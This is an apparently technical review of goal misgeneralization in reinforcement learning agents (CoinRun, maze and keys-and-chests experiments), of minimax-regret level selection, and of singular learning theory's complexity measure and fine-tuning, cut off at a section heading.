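In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

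This can be hard to see from the success rate alone, because the moved coin often lies on the agent's way. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin collected it in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have collected slightly more coins because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. But Langosco and colleagues' agent also missed the coin less often than a policy that treats it as invisible, so the coin may have attracted the agent slightly.

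When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, so "go to the end" doesn't quite describe its behavior either. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. Reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right therefore all fitted the training levels, and the policy and critic generalized differently even though they shared most of their visual processing.

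Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent's internal activity represents the coin. They trained a second program to decide at each step whether an expert should take over. When this program received the game screen, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. When it received only the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer, it called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and most of these calls came near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, since calling the expert at ledges worked so well that using a faint trace of the coin would have improved the program's performance little.

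The network may well not learn what a coin looks like, because an agent that always reaches the end of the level already earns nearly the maximum return, which leaves the gradient close to zero.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. An agent that ignored the coin would have lost little reward. If it still collected 59% of the moved coins, it would have lost at most 41% of the reward on 2% of the levels, or about 0.8% overall. Another replication, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level also collected coins placed anywhere else.

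### Cheese, corners and a yellow line

Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour in mazes, where a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region around the corner. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This makes sense, since heading for the corner is still a good way to begin when the cheese is near it.

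In another maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where the red line blocked the way to it. The training reward gives no basis for calling this a mistake, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line.

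A third environment shows that the two goals need not earn exactly the same reward. The agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key the agent picked up let it open another chest. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

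### What decided between the goals

Langosco and colleagues proposed that training favours goals that are easier to learn because they use simpler features, use features that suit the network, or give more frequent feedback, as keys do. Their experiments tested only how often the training levels distinguish between the goals, but other researchers have since tested some of the other influences.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) contains the best test of visibility. Its mazes held cheese and a dish, which were in the same place in most training levels. The network's input consisted of several grids, one of which marked the cheese, and the experimenters could vary how many marked the dish. The two goals were otherwise symmetric. With one grid for the dish, agents mostly learned to go for the cheese, even when few training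 levels separated it from the dish. With more grids for the dish, agents under ordinary training became much more likely to go for the dish. The reward was the same throughout, so the difference came from how prominently the input showed each object.

The yellow gem result also depended on visibility. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that shrinking the game image for the network made line objects disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

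Their explanation is that an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, because a screen makes yellow from red and green light and the network receives the two separately. In the green channel, a green line against a black background looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while a red line is invisible. In the red channel, the reverse is true. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by giving agents a choice between a red line and a green line on black backgrounds. The agents' choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape was largely an arbitrary choice of channel, which the random seed could change.

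Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trains a single agent can't tell whether it is typical.

Simplicity is a plausible explanation for CoinRun, since moving right requires no coin detector, but Langosco and colleagues did not measure the complexity of either goal. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent in a gridworld learned to head for the corner before it learned to head straight for the cheese, and that a measure of the agent's complexity rose as its regret fell.

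The evidence on architecture is weaker. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross and then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape influenced their choices more than colour, the opposite of the original yellow gem result. Brown and Young attribute this to a known tendency of convolutional networks, the usual type for images, but they tested only one architecture. Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, so this tendency alone cannot explain why the results differ. The two studies also used different objects, colours and mazes.

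### How earlier goals affect later ones

Brown and Young were mainly interested in training in stages. They trained some agents on one target and then on another, and found that the agents still preferred features of the first target after the second stage. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew, and their preference for the new feature grew less than it would have if that feature had appeared alone.

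A small model reproduced much of this behaviour. In it, each feature has a value, and the agent usually picks the object whose features have the higher total value. Training raises the target's total to a fixed level, mostly by increasing the values of the features that are easiest to learn.

For example, suppose the level is 5, all features start at 0, and shapes take four times as much of any increase as colours. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. The agent would then choose a blue cross over a red ring about 95% of the time. Now training switches to a red ring, which is already worth 1 because it is red. Training adds the missing 4 points, with 3.2 going to "ring" and 0.8 to "red". The final values are 4 for "cross", 3.2 for "ring" and 1.8 for "red", so the agent would still choose a blue cross over a blue ring about 69% of the time, even though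 it was trained most recently on rings. Reversing the order of training would reverse this preference.

As in linear regression, training ends at the solution nearest its starting point, but here distance is measured in ten numbers that summarize the agent's preferences rather than in the network's 4.8 million parameters.

Brown and Young fitted a single model with 57 constants to the choices of 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. This is good evidence that misgeneralized goals can be predictable, at least within one family of tasks. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained little of the overall variation. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed, so their data don't directly show how much an agent's preferences would change if they repeated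 its training.

### Choosing training levels by regret

If a few levels that distinguish the goals can determine which one the agent learns, an engineer can try to train the agent more on those levels. This is difficult when nobody knows what the unintended goal will be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose selecting levels by the agent's regret on each level.

They first prove a theorem that shows why ordinary training is risky. Suppose the return on each level lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses nothing on those levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best. If training stops within 0.01 of the best return, it can stop at this policy. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it.

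In practice, the rare levels also provide little gradient. The average gradient weights each level by its frequency, so if one level in a thousand has the cheese elsewhere, those levels get a thousandth of the weight. A batch of 256 levels has a 77% chance of containing none of them. Even when one appears, an agent that has learned to go straight to the corner will seldom find the cheese and receive the reward that could correct it. Likewise, the robot's actions at the junction received less gradient as they became rarer.

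Minimax-regret training adds an adversary, a program that selects the levels on which the agent's regret is highest. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and close to the maximum regret when the cheese is far away, so the adversary selects levels with the cheese far from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, however training reaches it, has a return within ε of the best on any mixture of the available levels. The simplest version of the proof assumes the agent sees the whole level.

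An adversary that selected levels only for low returns would do much worse. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, about 80% of the levels it stored for one maze task were impossible to solve. These levels have zero regret, because no policy could do better, and the agent learns nothing from them.

They compared ordinary training with two practical adversaries. One stores high-regret levels and replays them. The other also edits copies of them, for example by moving a few walls. Editing matters when levels that separate the goals are scarce, because it can turn one useful level into many.

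Under ordinary training, agents did not reliably go for the cheese until it was away from the corner in about 10% of levels. With either adversary, 1% was enough. In the cheese-and-dish maze, ordinary training needed only about 1% of levels to distinguish the two goals. The stronger adversary, which was given the true best return for each level, prevented most of the misgeneralization in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

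These thresholds and the 2% in CoinRun show that the size of the penalty does not determine the result. With 1% of the cheese moved, an agent that goes to the corner loses up to 1% of the return, about as much as one that ignores the coin in CoinRun, yet ordinary training failed in the maze and mostly succeeded in CoinRun. This may be because an agent running right collects many moved coins by accident and is rewarded for it, while a mouse on its way to the corner passes the cheese less often.

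The method failed when no training level separated the goals and the edits could not create one. When the edits could move the cheese, training succeeded even if no such levels existed at the start. Agents trained with the adversaries still missed the cheese in some positions.

The worst failure came in a version of the keys and chests task. Outside an experiment, nobody knows the best possible return on a level, so the program has to estimate it. Here it used the agent's best score on that level so far. Agents rarely opened all the chests by chance in levels with few chests, so these estimates were too low and the important levels appeared to have little regret. The stronger adversary then did worse than ordinary training because it stored more of the wrong levels.

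Longer training can sometimes help instead, as expected when the unintended goal is only nearly optimal. In the cheese-and-dish maze, when one level in a thousand separated the two goals, the policy gradually shifted to the intended goal after 200 million steps of ordinary training. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

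All of this assumes the reward is correct on the rare levels. If a designer has not decided whether colour or shape should count, an adversary can still find a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, but there is no correct reward to train on in that maze.

### One network with several goals

Describing each agent as having learned one goal or the other, as we have so far, can be wrong. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, which studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks. During training, the cheese had always been somewhere in the top right five-by-five region. They tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the route to it split at some point from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

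A simple statistical model predicted whether the mouse would go to the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The model used the cheese's straight-line distances from the corner and the fork, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close. Straight-line distance seemed to matter even after accounting for the number of steps, though an efficient cheese-seeker would care only about the steps. Mini and colleagues are less sure of this effect because the distances are closely related.

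They also found part of the mechanism. Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing their activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. There are 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, and setting just one of them, in one of these channels, to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. These experiments go further than tests for world models that only recover information from behaviour, because they show that the network uses the information to choose its moves.

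Editing the channels gave only partial control of the mouse. Moving the real cheese steered it better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. The mouse was also harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the corner. Mini and colleagues could weaken its pursuit of the cheese by subtracting the activity that the cheese normally caused, and could strengthen its attraction to the corner by adding a different pattern. Adding the cheese activity or subtracting the corner pattern had little effect.

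The training levels may explain why this network responds to cheese, whereas Trinh and colleagues found no sign of the coin in their CoinRun agent. Going to the corner brought the mouse close to the reward, but it still had to find the cheese among up to 25 squares. Going to the corner and seeking cheese both helped it reach the reward, so training did not select against either. Two similar networks, trained with the cheese in a one-by-one or two-by-two region, did not pursue cheese outside the five-by-five corner at all.

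The network could also be described as having a single goal that gives some weight to cheese and some to the corner, with nearer things counting for more. For predicting behaviour, this is much the same as having two goals whose influence depends on the maze. Either way, testing the network in one maze and labelling it a cheese-seeker or a corner-seeker would give wrong predictions for many others. A useful prediction has to specify when the network goes to the cheese and when it goes to the corner, and Mini and colleagues' three distances still left about one maze in six unexplained.

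## A gridworld agent that learns in stages: degenerate parameters and simplicity

Agents trained in the cheese mazes ended up going for the corner, the cheese or some mixture of the two. In a simpler version without inner walls, Elliott and colleagues saw individual agents head for the corner first and learn to go straight to the cheese much later. They explain this order with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory measures how simple a solution is by how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters around it shrinks as the cutoff for "near-optimal" gets stricter. The volume estimates used to compare random search with gradient descent don't measure this rate.

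### How fast the volume shrinks

Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and its loss is w². The loss stays below a cutoff ε as long as w is within √ε of zero. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the width of this range from 0.2 to 0.02. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), and the same change shrinks it only from about 0.63 to 0.2.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent in this relationship, so it is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe it as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter setting when the permitted loss is halved. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to the LLC. If d parameters each contribute a separate squared term, their exponents add up to d/2. A solution with an LLC below d/2 is called degenerate, because its parameters have more freedom than at an ordinary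 quadratic minimum. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats twice the LLC as the effective number of parameters.

In general, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain, the volume for small ε is approximately

c × ε^LLC × (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that usually matters much less than the LLC.

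The LLC avoids one problem with using curvature to measure flatness. For the loss (ab − 1)² from the discussion of flat minima, the curvature differs greatly between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although both points give the same function. The LLC is 1/2 at both, because the low-loss region around each point is a strip whose width shrinks like √ε.

But the exponent alone does not determine the size of a region at a particular cutoff. Compare the losses 0.01w² and 100w⁴. At a cutoff of 0.01, the first stays within the cutoff for |w| up to 1 and the second only up to 0.1, even though the second has the lower LLC. The second range is wider only when the cutoff is below one millionth.

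### Trading regret against complexity

The theory's main results concern Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over parameter settings and gives more weight to those that fit the data, which produces the posterior. Elliott and colleagues adapt this to reinforcement learning by multiplying the prior weight of each setting by e^(−n × regret), where n is the number of episodes observed and the regret is estimated from those episodes. The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the total weight of its settings.

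A rough argument gives the formula for the free energy. Within a region, settings lose most of their weight once their regret is more than about 1/n above the region's minimum. The volume of the remaining settings is proportional to (1/n)^LLC, and each has a weight of about e^(−n × regret). Multiplying the two and taking minus the logarithm gives

free energy ≈ n × regret + LLC × log n.

The posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy. If two regions have the same regret, it favours the more degenerate one, which has the lower LLC, by a factor that grows as a power of the number of episodes, n. If their LLCs differ by 1/2, the factor after 10,000 episodes is 10,000^(1/2), or 100.

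A worse policy can also win for a while. Suppose policy A has a higher regret than policy B but a lower LLC. The cost of A's extra regret grows in proportion to n, while the cost of B's extra complexity grows only with log n. The posterior therefore prefers A until

n / log n = (LLC gap) / (regret gap).

If the LLC gap is 1 and the regret gap is 0.01, the switch comes at about 650 episodes. With more data, the posterior moves quickly to B because weights depend exponentially on free energy. Elliott and colleagues predict that ordinary training should look similar, with long periods of little improvement between sudden drops in regret, and that the LLC should rise with each drop.

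### Corner first, cheese later

They tested this on a 13 × 13 grid with walls around the edge, leaving 121 open squares. A mouse moves one square at a time and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted so that shorter routes are worth more. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of training episodes and on a random square in the other 60%. A convolutional network chose the moves. It was trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm that learns from sampled episodes, using 9,600 episodes per update and no baseline.

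After briefly moving at random, a typical agent went through three phases. Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC at several points in each phase for 25 agents that differed only in their random seed.

| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation between estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
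| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

As predicted, the LLC estimate rose sharply as regret fell at each transition. The 40% share and the discount factor of 0.98 were chosen because they produced both transitions most often, so the two-step pattern is less consistent in general. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the cheese placed at random in 60% or 70% of episodes, agents went straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

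If training stopped during phase 2, the agent would head for the corner. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a simpler policy can be the best choice for a Bayesian learner with that amount of data, whereas the usual explanation would be that training was too short. If the same applies to gradient descent, some unintended goals are temporary, and how long they last depends on how much reward they lose and how much simpler they are. This would fit the earlier finding that longer training can shift an agent from the unintended goal to the intended one.

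### A fall in complexity with little change in behaviour

The result most relevant to ties came in phase 3, after the agents had learned to reach the cheese. In every run, the LLC estimate gradually fell, although the regret and the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues conclude that training was moving to simpler parameter settings for much the same behaviour. If so, training was selecting among parameters that implement one policy, which could not be detected from the rewards alone. The total size of the weights rose throughout training, so the fall in the LLC estimate did not come from the weights shrinking.

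The fall might also partly reflect selection among tied policies. Most squares have several shortest paths to the cheese, so the optimal policy is not unique. An agent could change which path it takes without changing its regret, and it would still count as being in phase 3.

The other possibility is that the agent simply became more confident. Suppose the right action's logit is 3 higher than that of a single wrong action, so the agent errs 4.7% of the time under softmax. Reducing this gap by 1 raises the error rate by 7.2 percentage points, but if the gap starts at 6, the same reduction raises it by only 0.4 points. Policy gradient training keeps widening such gaps, which makes the policy less sensitive to small parameter changes. This could lower the LLC estimate without any internal reorganization. Comparing networks with the same action probabilities would help separate the two explanations.

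Elliott and colleagues also estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the policies of phases 2 and 3 are equally good. The estimates often still showed a spike or a change in slope at the transition between the phases. This hints that a change of goal might be detectable from the geometry around a network's parameters even when both goals lead to the same actions. However, these estimates were much noisier, and the researchers already knew when each transition had happened.

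### From the posterior to gradient descent

The theorem describes a posterior, which gradient descent does not compute. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, stresses that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning. Elliott and colleagues call the relationship between their posterior and gradient descent an open problem, and use the theorem only to generate predictions to test.

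The theorem also requires that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds when actions have predictable effects, as in the gridworld, but fails if chance can raise an episode's return above that expectation. The proof assumes that some parameter setting is exactly optimal, but softmax always gives wrong moves some probability. It also requires smooth (analytic) functions, while the gridworld network uses ReLU units, which have a kink at zero.

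Comparing the phases requires more justification, because the formula applies to local minima of the regret and Phase 1 does not look like one. When the mouse is at the top wall, moving up wastes a step, so even a slightly higher probability of moving left there would reduce regret. Phase 1 could still be a local minimum if no small change to the network's parameters produces this small change in its policy, but that would have to be shown. At a local minimum that is not a global one, the theorem also needs a condition on how much the regret estimates vary, which Elliott and colleagues say must be checked case by case.

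The formula can also be compared numerically with the experiment. Suppose, for illustration, that the regret gap between phases 2 and 3 were 0.01. The mean LLC estimates differ by about 203, so n / log n would have to reach about 20,250, which happens at n ≈ 252,000. At 9,600 episodes per update, that is about 26 updates.

The actual gap is much larger. An agent in phase 2 never moves right or down, so it misses about 71% of the randomly placed cheese. With a discount factor of 0.98, this lowers its average return by about 0.37. The threshold then falls to about 4,600 episodes, fewer than half the episodes in a single update. But in the run that Elliott and colleagues show, the agent was still in phase 2 after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million episodes. Counting each episode as a tiny fraction of an observation could reconcile the formula with this result, but the theory does not specify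 the fraction.

The timing of the first transition is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Across their settings, Elliott and colleagues found that the number of updates before the change from phase 1 to phase 2 was close to

−180 + 688 × (share of episodes with randomly placed cheese) + 15.1 / (1 − discount factor).

Agents with a higher discount factor took longer to leave phase 1, which makes sense because detours reduce their return less. But agents also took longer when more of the cheese was placed at random. The paper notes that this increases the incentive to leave phase 1, so the formula predicts an earlier change unless the LLC gap also grows. Gradient descent might be slower for another reason, such as a weaker or less consistent gradient.

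Some theory supports a link between the two kinds of learning. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. It concludes that, with reasonable settings, SGD spreads out around a solution roughly as a posterior would, after allowing for which regions SGD can reach. This result concerns behaviour near a solution that training has already found, so it gives less reason to expect training to choose between distant solutions as a posterior would.

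The plain and natural policy gradients ended at different policies in the corridor problem, but the LLC was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference. Different optimizers can also reach solutions with very different LLCs. In one experiment in *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), the LLC estimated for one block of the network differed thirtyfold between solutions from SGD and from AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights.

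### What the estimates measure

Researchers can rarely compute an LLC exactly, so they estimate it by sampling parameter settings near the trained ones. The usual sampler follows the gradient of the loss while adding random noise, and a penalty keeps it near its starting point. The estimate is

S × (average loss of the samples − loss at the starting point),

where S is a number that sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. For a loss of w², the average loss of the samples is 1/(2S), which gives an estimate of 1/2. For w⁴, it is 1/(4S), which gives 1/4. Both match the definition, provided the sampler works and the penalty is weak.

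Hitchcock and Hoogland note that nobody has proved the samplers reliable for neural networks, and that existing guarantees depend on assumptions that degenerate solutions tend to violate. They therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices, because the exact LLCs of these networks are known. The best sampler, which adapts its step sizes to recent gradients, recovered useful information in networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Elliott and colleagues used the same sampler, but regret in a gridworld is a different kind of function from the ones in those tests.

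The LLC estimates used S = 1,000, so an estimate of 329 in phase 3 means that the sampled agents had an average regret about 0.33 higher than the trained agent, nearly the whole gap in regret between phases 2 and 3. The samples were therefore mostly poor agents, whereas the LLC is defined by what happens as the permitted regret shrinks to zero. The estimates still show that phase 3 policies are easier to damage than phase 1 policies, but it is less clear that the estimates measure the exponent in the free energy formula.

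A policy that is already bad also has less room to get worse, which could produce some of the staircase by itself. Elliott and colleagues address a related concern by showing that the LLC estimates are not a linear function of regret. But a ceiling on regret could produce a nonlinear relationship, so their test does not rule out this explanation.

Other work has found similar problems. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, sampler settings chosen for one network did not carry over to another, where they gave a noisy LLC estimate of 157 ± 57. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) shows that curvature can be too slight to detect above the sampler's noise and still change the true LLC.

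### Does a low LLC mean a simple solution?

Even a perfect measurement would not show whether "simple" in this sense means what people usually mean by it. Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that it need not. He describes a machine with 15 parameters that fits polynomials, and says it would be biased toward a complicated polynomial over a simple one because more parameter changes leave the complicated one unchanged. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the gridworld study, replied that he was not sure which of the two had the lower LLC, but agreed that machines with this kind of bias can exist.

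A machine with one parameter, t, makes the point exactly. Let its prediction for an input x be

1 − t + t × x⁴ + t(1 − t)².

Suppose the only training example is that the answer for x = 1 is 1. The squared error is then t²(1 − t)⁴. It is zero at t = 0, where the machine always predicts 1, and at t = 1, where it predicts x⁴. Near t = 0 the error behaves like t², so the LLC is 1/2. Near t = 1 it behaves like (1 − t)⁴, so the LLC is 1/4. If the same example is repeated many times, the posterior will favour x⁴, although most people would call the constant prediction simpler.

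Skalse concludes that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks do well on new data, because that depends on which functions the architecture makes easy to represent. Skalse's preferred explanation is essentially the volume hypothesis. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré replies that studying this would also count as part of singular learning theory.

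In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet largely accepts the criticism. He says the theory explains much of how a model with more parameters than data can do well on new data at all, but not why neural networks in particular usually do. Another commenter calls the polynomial example pathological and expects low LLCs to correspond to simple functions in practice. Skalse agrees that they probably do for neural networks, but points out that this is an additional assumption.

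Skalse and the theory's defenders mostly agree about the mathematics. The additional assumption is plausible for the gridworld, since "always go up or left" needs no information about the cheese. But nobody can yet use the theory to determine which of two goals of a language model has the lower LLC.

Skalse does not object to treating SGD as approximately Bayesian, but another commenter thinks the difference matters more than most people realize, citing networks that memorize modular addition when a solution that generalizes is available. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob points out that the free energy formula becomes exact as the amount of data tends to infinity, but that with finite data its error could be enormous in a network with many parameters. The formula also treats flat directions as exactly flat. For example, a loss of w⁴ + 0.000001w² has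 an LLC of 1/2, yet it is practically indistinguishable from w⁴ until the loss cutoff is close to one in a trillion.

### Evidence from transformers

Most of the evidence that LLCs track learning in larger networks comes from transformers. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes a study by Hoogland and colleagues that used changes in the LLC to divide a transformer's training into stages. Many of these stages coincided with recognizable changes in the network's behaviour or internal structure. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, notes that researchers have mostly matched transitions to known events after training. Nobody had yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

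In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a more demanding test on Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model. They first identified 26 parts of the network that help it close brackets correctly, by removing or altering parts and measuring the effect. They then measured the geometry around all 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers at 154 points in training.

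The standard sampler failed a basic check because it typically moved each weight by several times that weight's size and changed the model's predictions. When Ji and colleagues kept the sampler close enough to the original weights to preserve the predictions, the penalty for moving away almost entirely determined its behavior. They instead calculated the curvature directly and counted the directions in which the loss rises noticeably, which approximates the LLC. This count has no natural cutoff. Over the upper part of the range they tried, increasing the sensitivity setting 100-fold multiplied the count by about 16.

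As a part's importance changed during training, the total curvature around it tended to change too (median correlation 0.51), though much of this was a trend shared by the whole model. The count of directions was more specific to each part, but it hardly followed changes in importance for the bracket-closing parts (0.09), compared with 0.47 for the others. Ji and colleagues explain that a part already in use can become more important by responding more strongly in the same directions, which leaves the count unchanged. At the end of training, an LLC estimate ranked the parts roughly in order of importance (correlation 0.64), but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

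Wang and Murfet provide the best evidence that the LLC can help predict which of several tied solutions training selects. They trained small transformers to decide whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. The omitted sequences show which rule it learned, because a counting network accepts all of them.

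Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the LLC of networks that had learned each rule. "Almost nested" sequences, which are correct apart from two extra closing parentheses at the end, raised the LLC of the nesting rule and hardly affected that of the counting rule. Both rules reject these sequences, so adding more of them does not break the tie in accuracy, but the theory predicts that it should favour counting.

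They then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. With the original data, the networks averaged 31% accuracy on the omitted sequences, where 100% would mean that all of them had learned nesting. With extra "almost nested" sequences, all 100 learned to count, and average accuracy fell to 0.4%. Adding "almost equal" sequences, which were meant to favour nesting, raised average accuracy to 49.7%.

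Wang and Murfet had meant the "almost equal" sequences to produce the second result by making counting more complex. Instead, the LLC of both rules fell, but it fell more for nesting, so the gap still moved in the intended direction. They suggest that the theory is accurate for tiny changes to the data and that these changes were too large.

The experiment also has a simpler explanation. An "almost nested" sequence differs from a correct one by a single pair of parentheses at the end, so training on these sequences might just help the model learn to count exactly. The LLC would then be one way to detect which examples help which rule, and its role in the posterior wouldn't be needed to explain the result. Wang and Murfet describe the link between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis that they think their results support.

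On the original data, some networks learned to count and others to check nesting, even with the same architecture and training examples, depending on the random seed and the order of the examples. By contrast, with enough data, a posterior would put almost all its weight on one rule unless the two rules' LLCs were nearly equal. Measuring the LLCs helped Wang and Murfet change the proportion of networks that learned each rule, but they could not have used the measurements to predict which rule the next network trained on the original data would learn.

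## Fine-tuning by reward or by example: staying close to the starting model

The networks that learned to check parentheses started from random weights, but developers of language models usually fine-tune an existing model, training it further on a new task. The existing model already gives some probability to many correct answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning selects the solution closest to the starting model. Their experiments show that it often stays closer than learning from examples does. Their theorem is stronger, but it is false for the plain policy gradient.

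### Many right answers to one question

In a small task called ParityMNIST, a network takes an image of a handwritten digit and outputs a digit. The output is correct if both digits are even or both are odd, so for an image of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct.

Suppose that, for an even image, the starting network gives each even label a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%, so it is right 80% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers supplied in the examples, so if they label every even image "0", the network learns to answer 0. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, so the network trains on its own answers, and any even label gets the same reward.

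Both methods can reach perfect accuracy, but at different distances from the starting policy. A policy that gives each even label a 20% probability has a KL divergence of about 0.22 from the starting policy. The divergence is 1.14 for a policy that splits its answers between 0 and 4, and 1.83 for one that always answers 0.

The first of these is the nearest perfect policy. We get it by conditioning the starting policy on success, which means deleting the wrong answers and dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, s. If a policy gives only right answers, its divergence from the starting policy equals its divergence from this conditioned policy plus log(1/s). Since log(1/s) is the same for every perfect policy and the other term is zero only for the conditioned policy, the conditioned policy is the nearest.

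### Less forgetting with reinforcement learning

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to explain why fine-tuning causes catastrophic forgetting of old skills. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward for success and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the supervised runs used correct answers from stronger language models as training examples.

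They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As the models trained by reinforcement learning improved on the new task, their scores on older tasks hardly changed. Models trained on examples lost much more, especially in mathematics.

Unlike copying, reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs and usually also learns from wrong answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry task.

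| | Model's own outputs | Outputs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from right answers only | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting |
| Learns from right and wrong answers | GRPO: little forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

Learning from wrong answers made little difference. The two on-policy methods also stayed closer to the starting model at the same accuracy. The experiment covers only one task and one model.

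### How well closeness predicts forgetting

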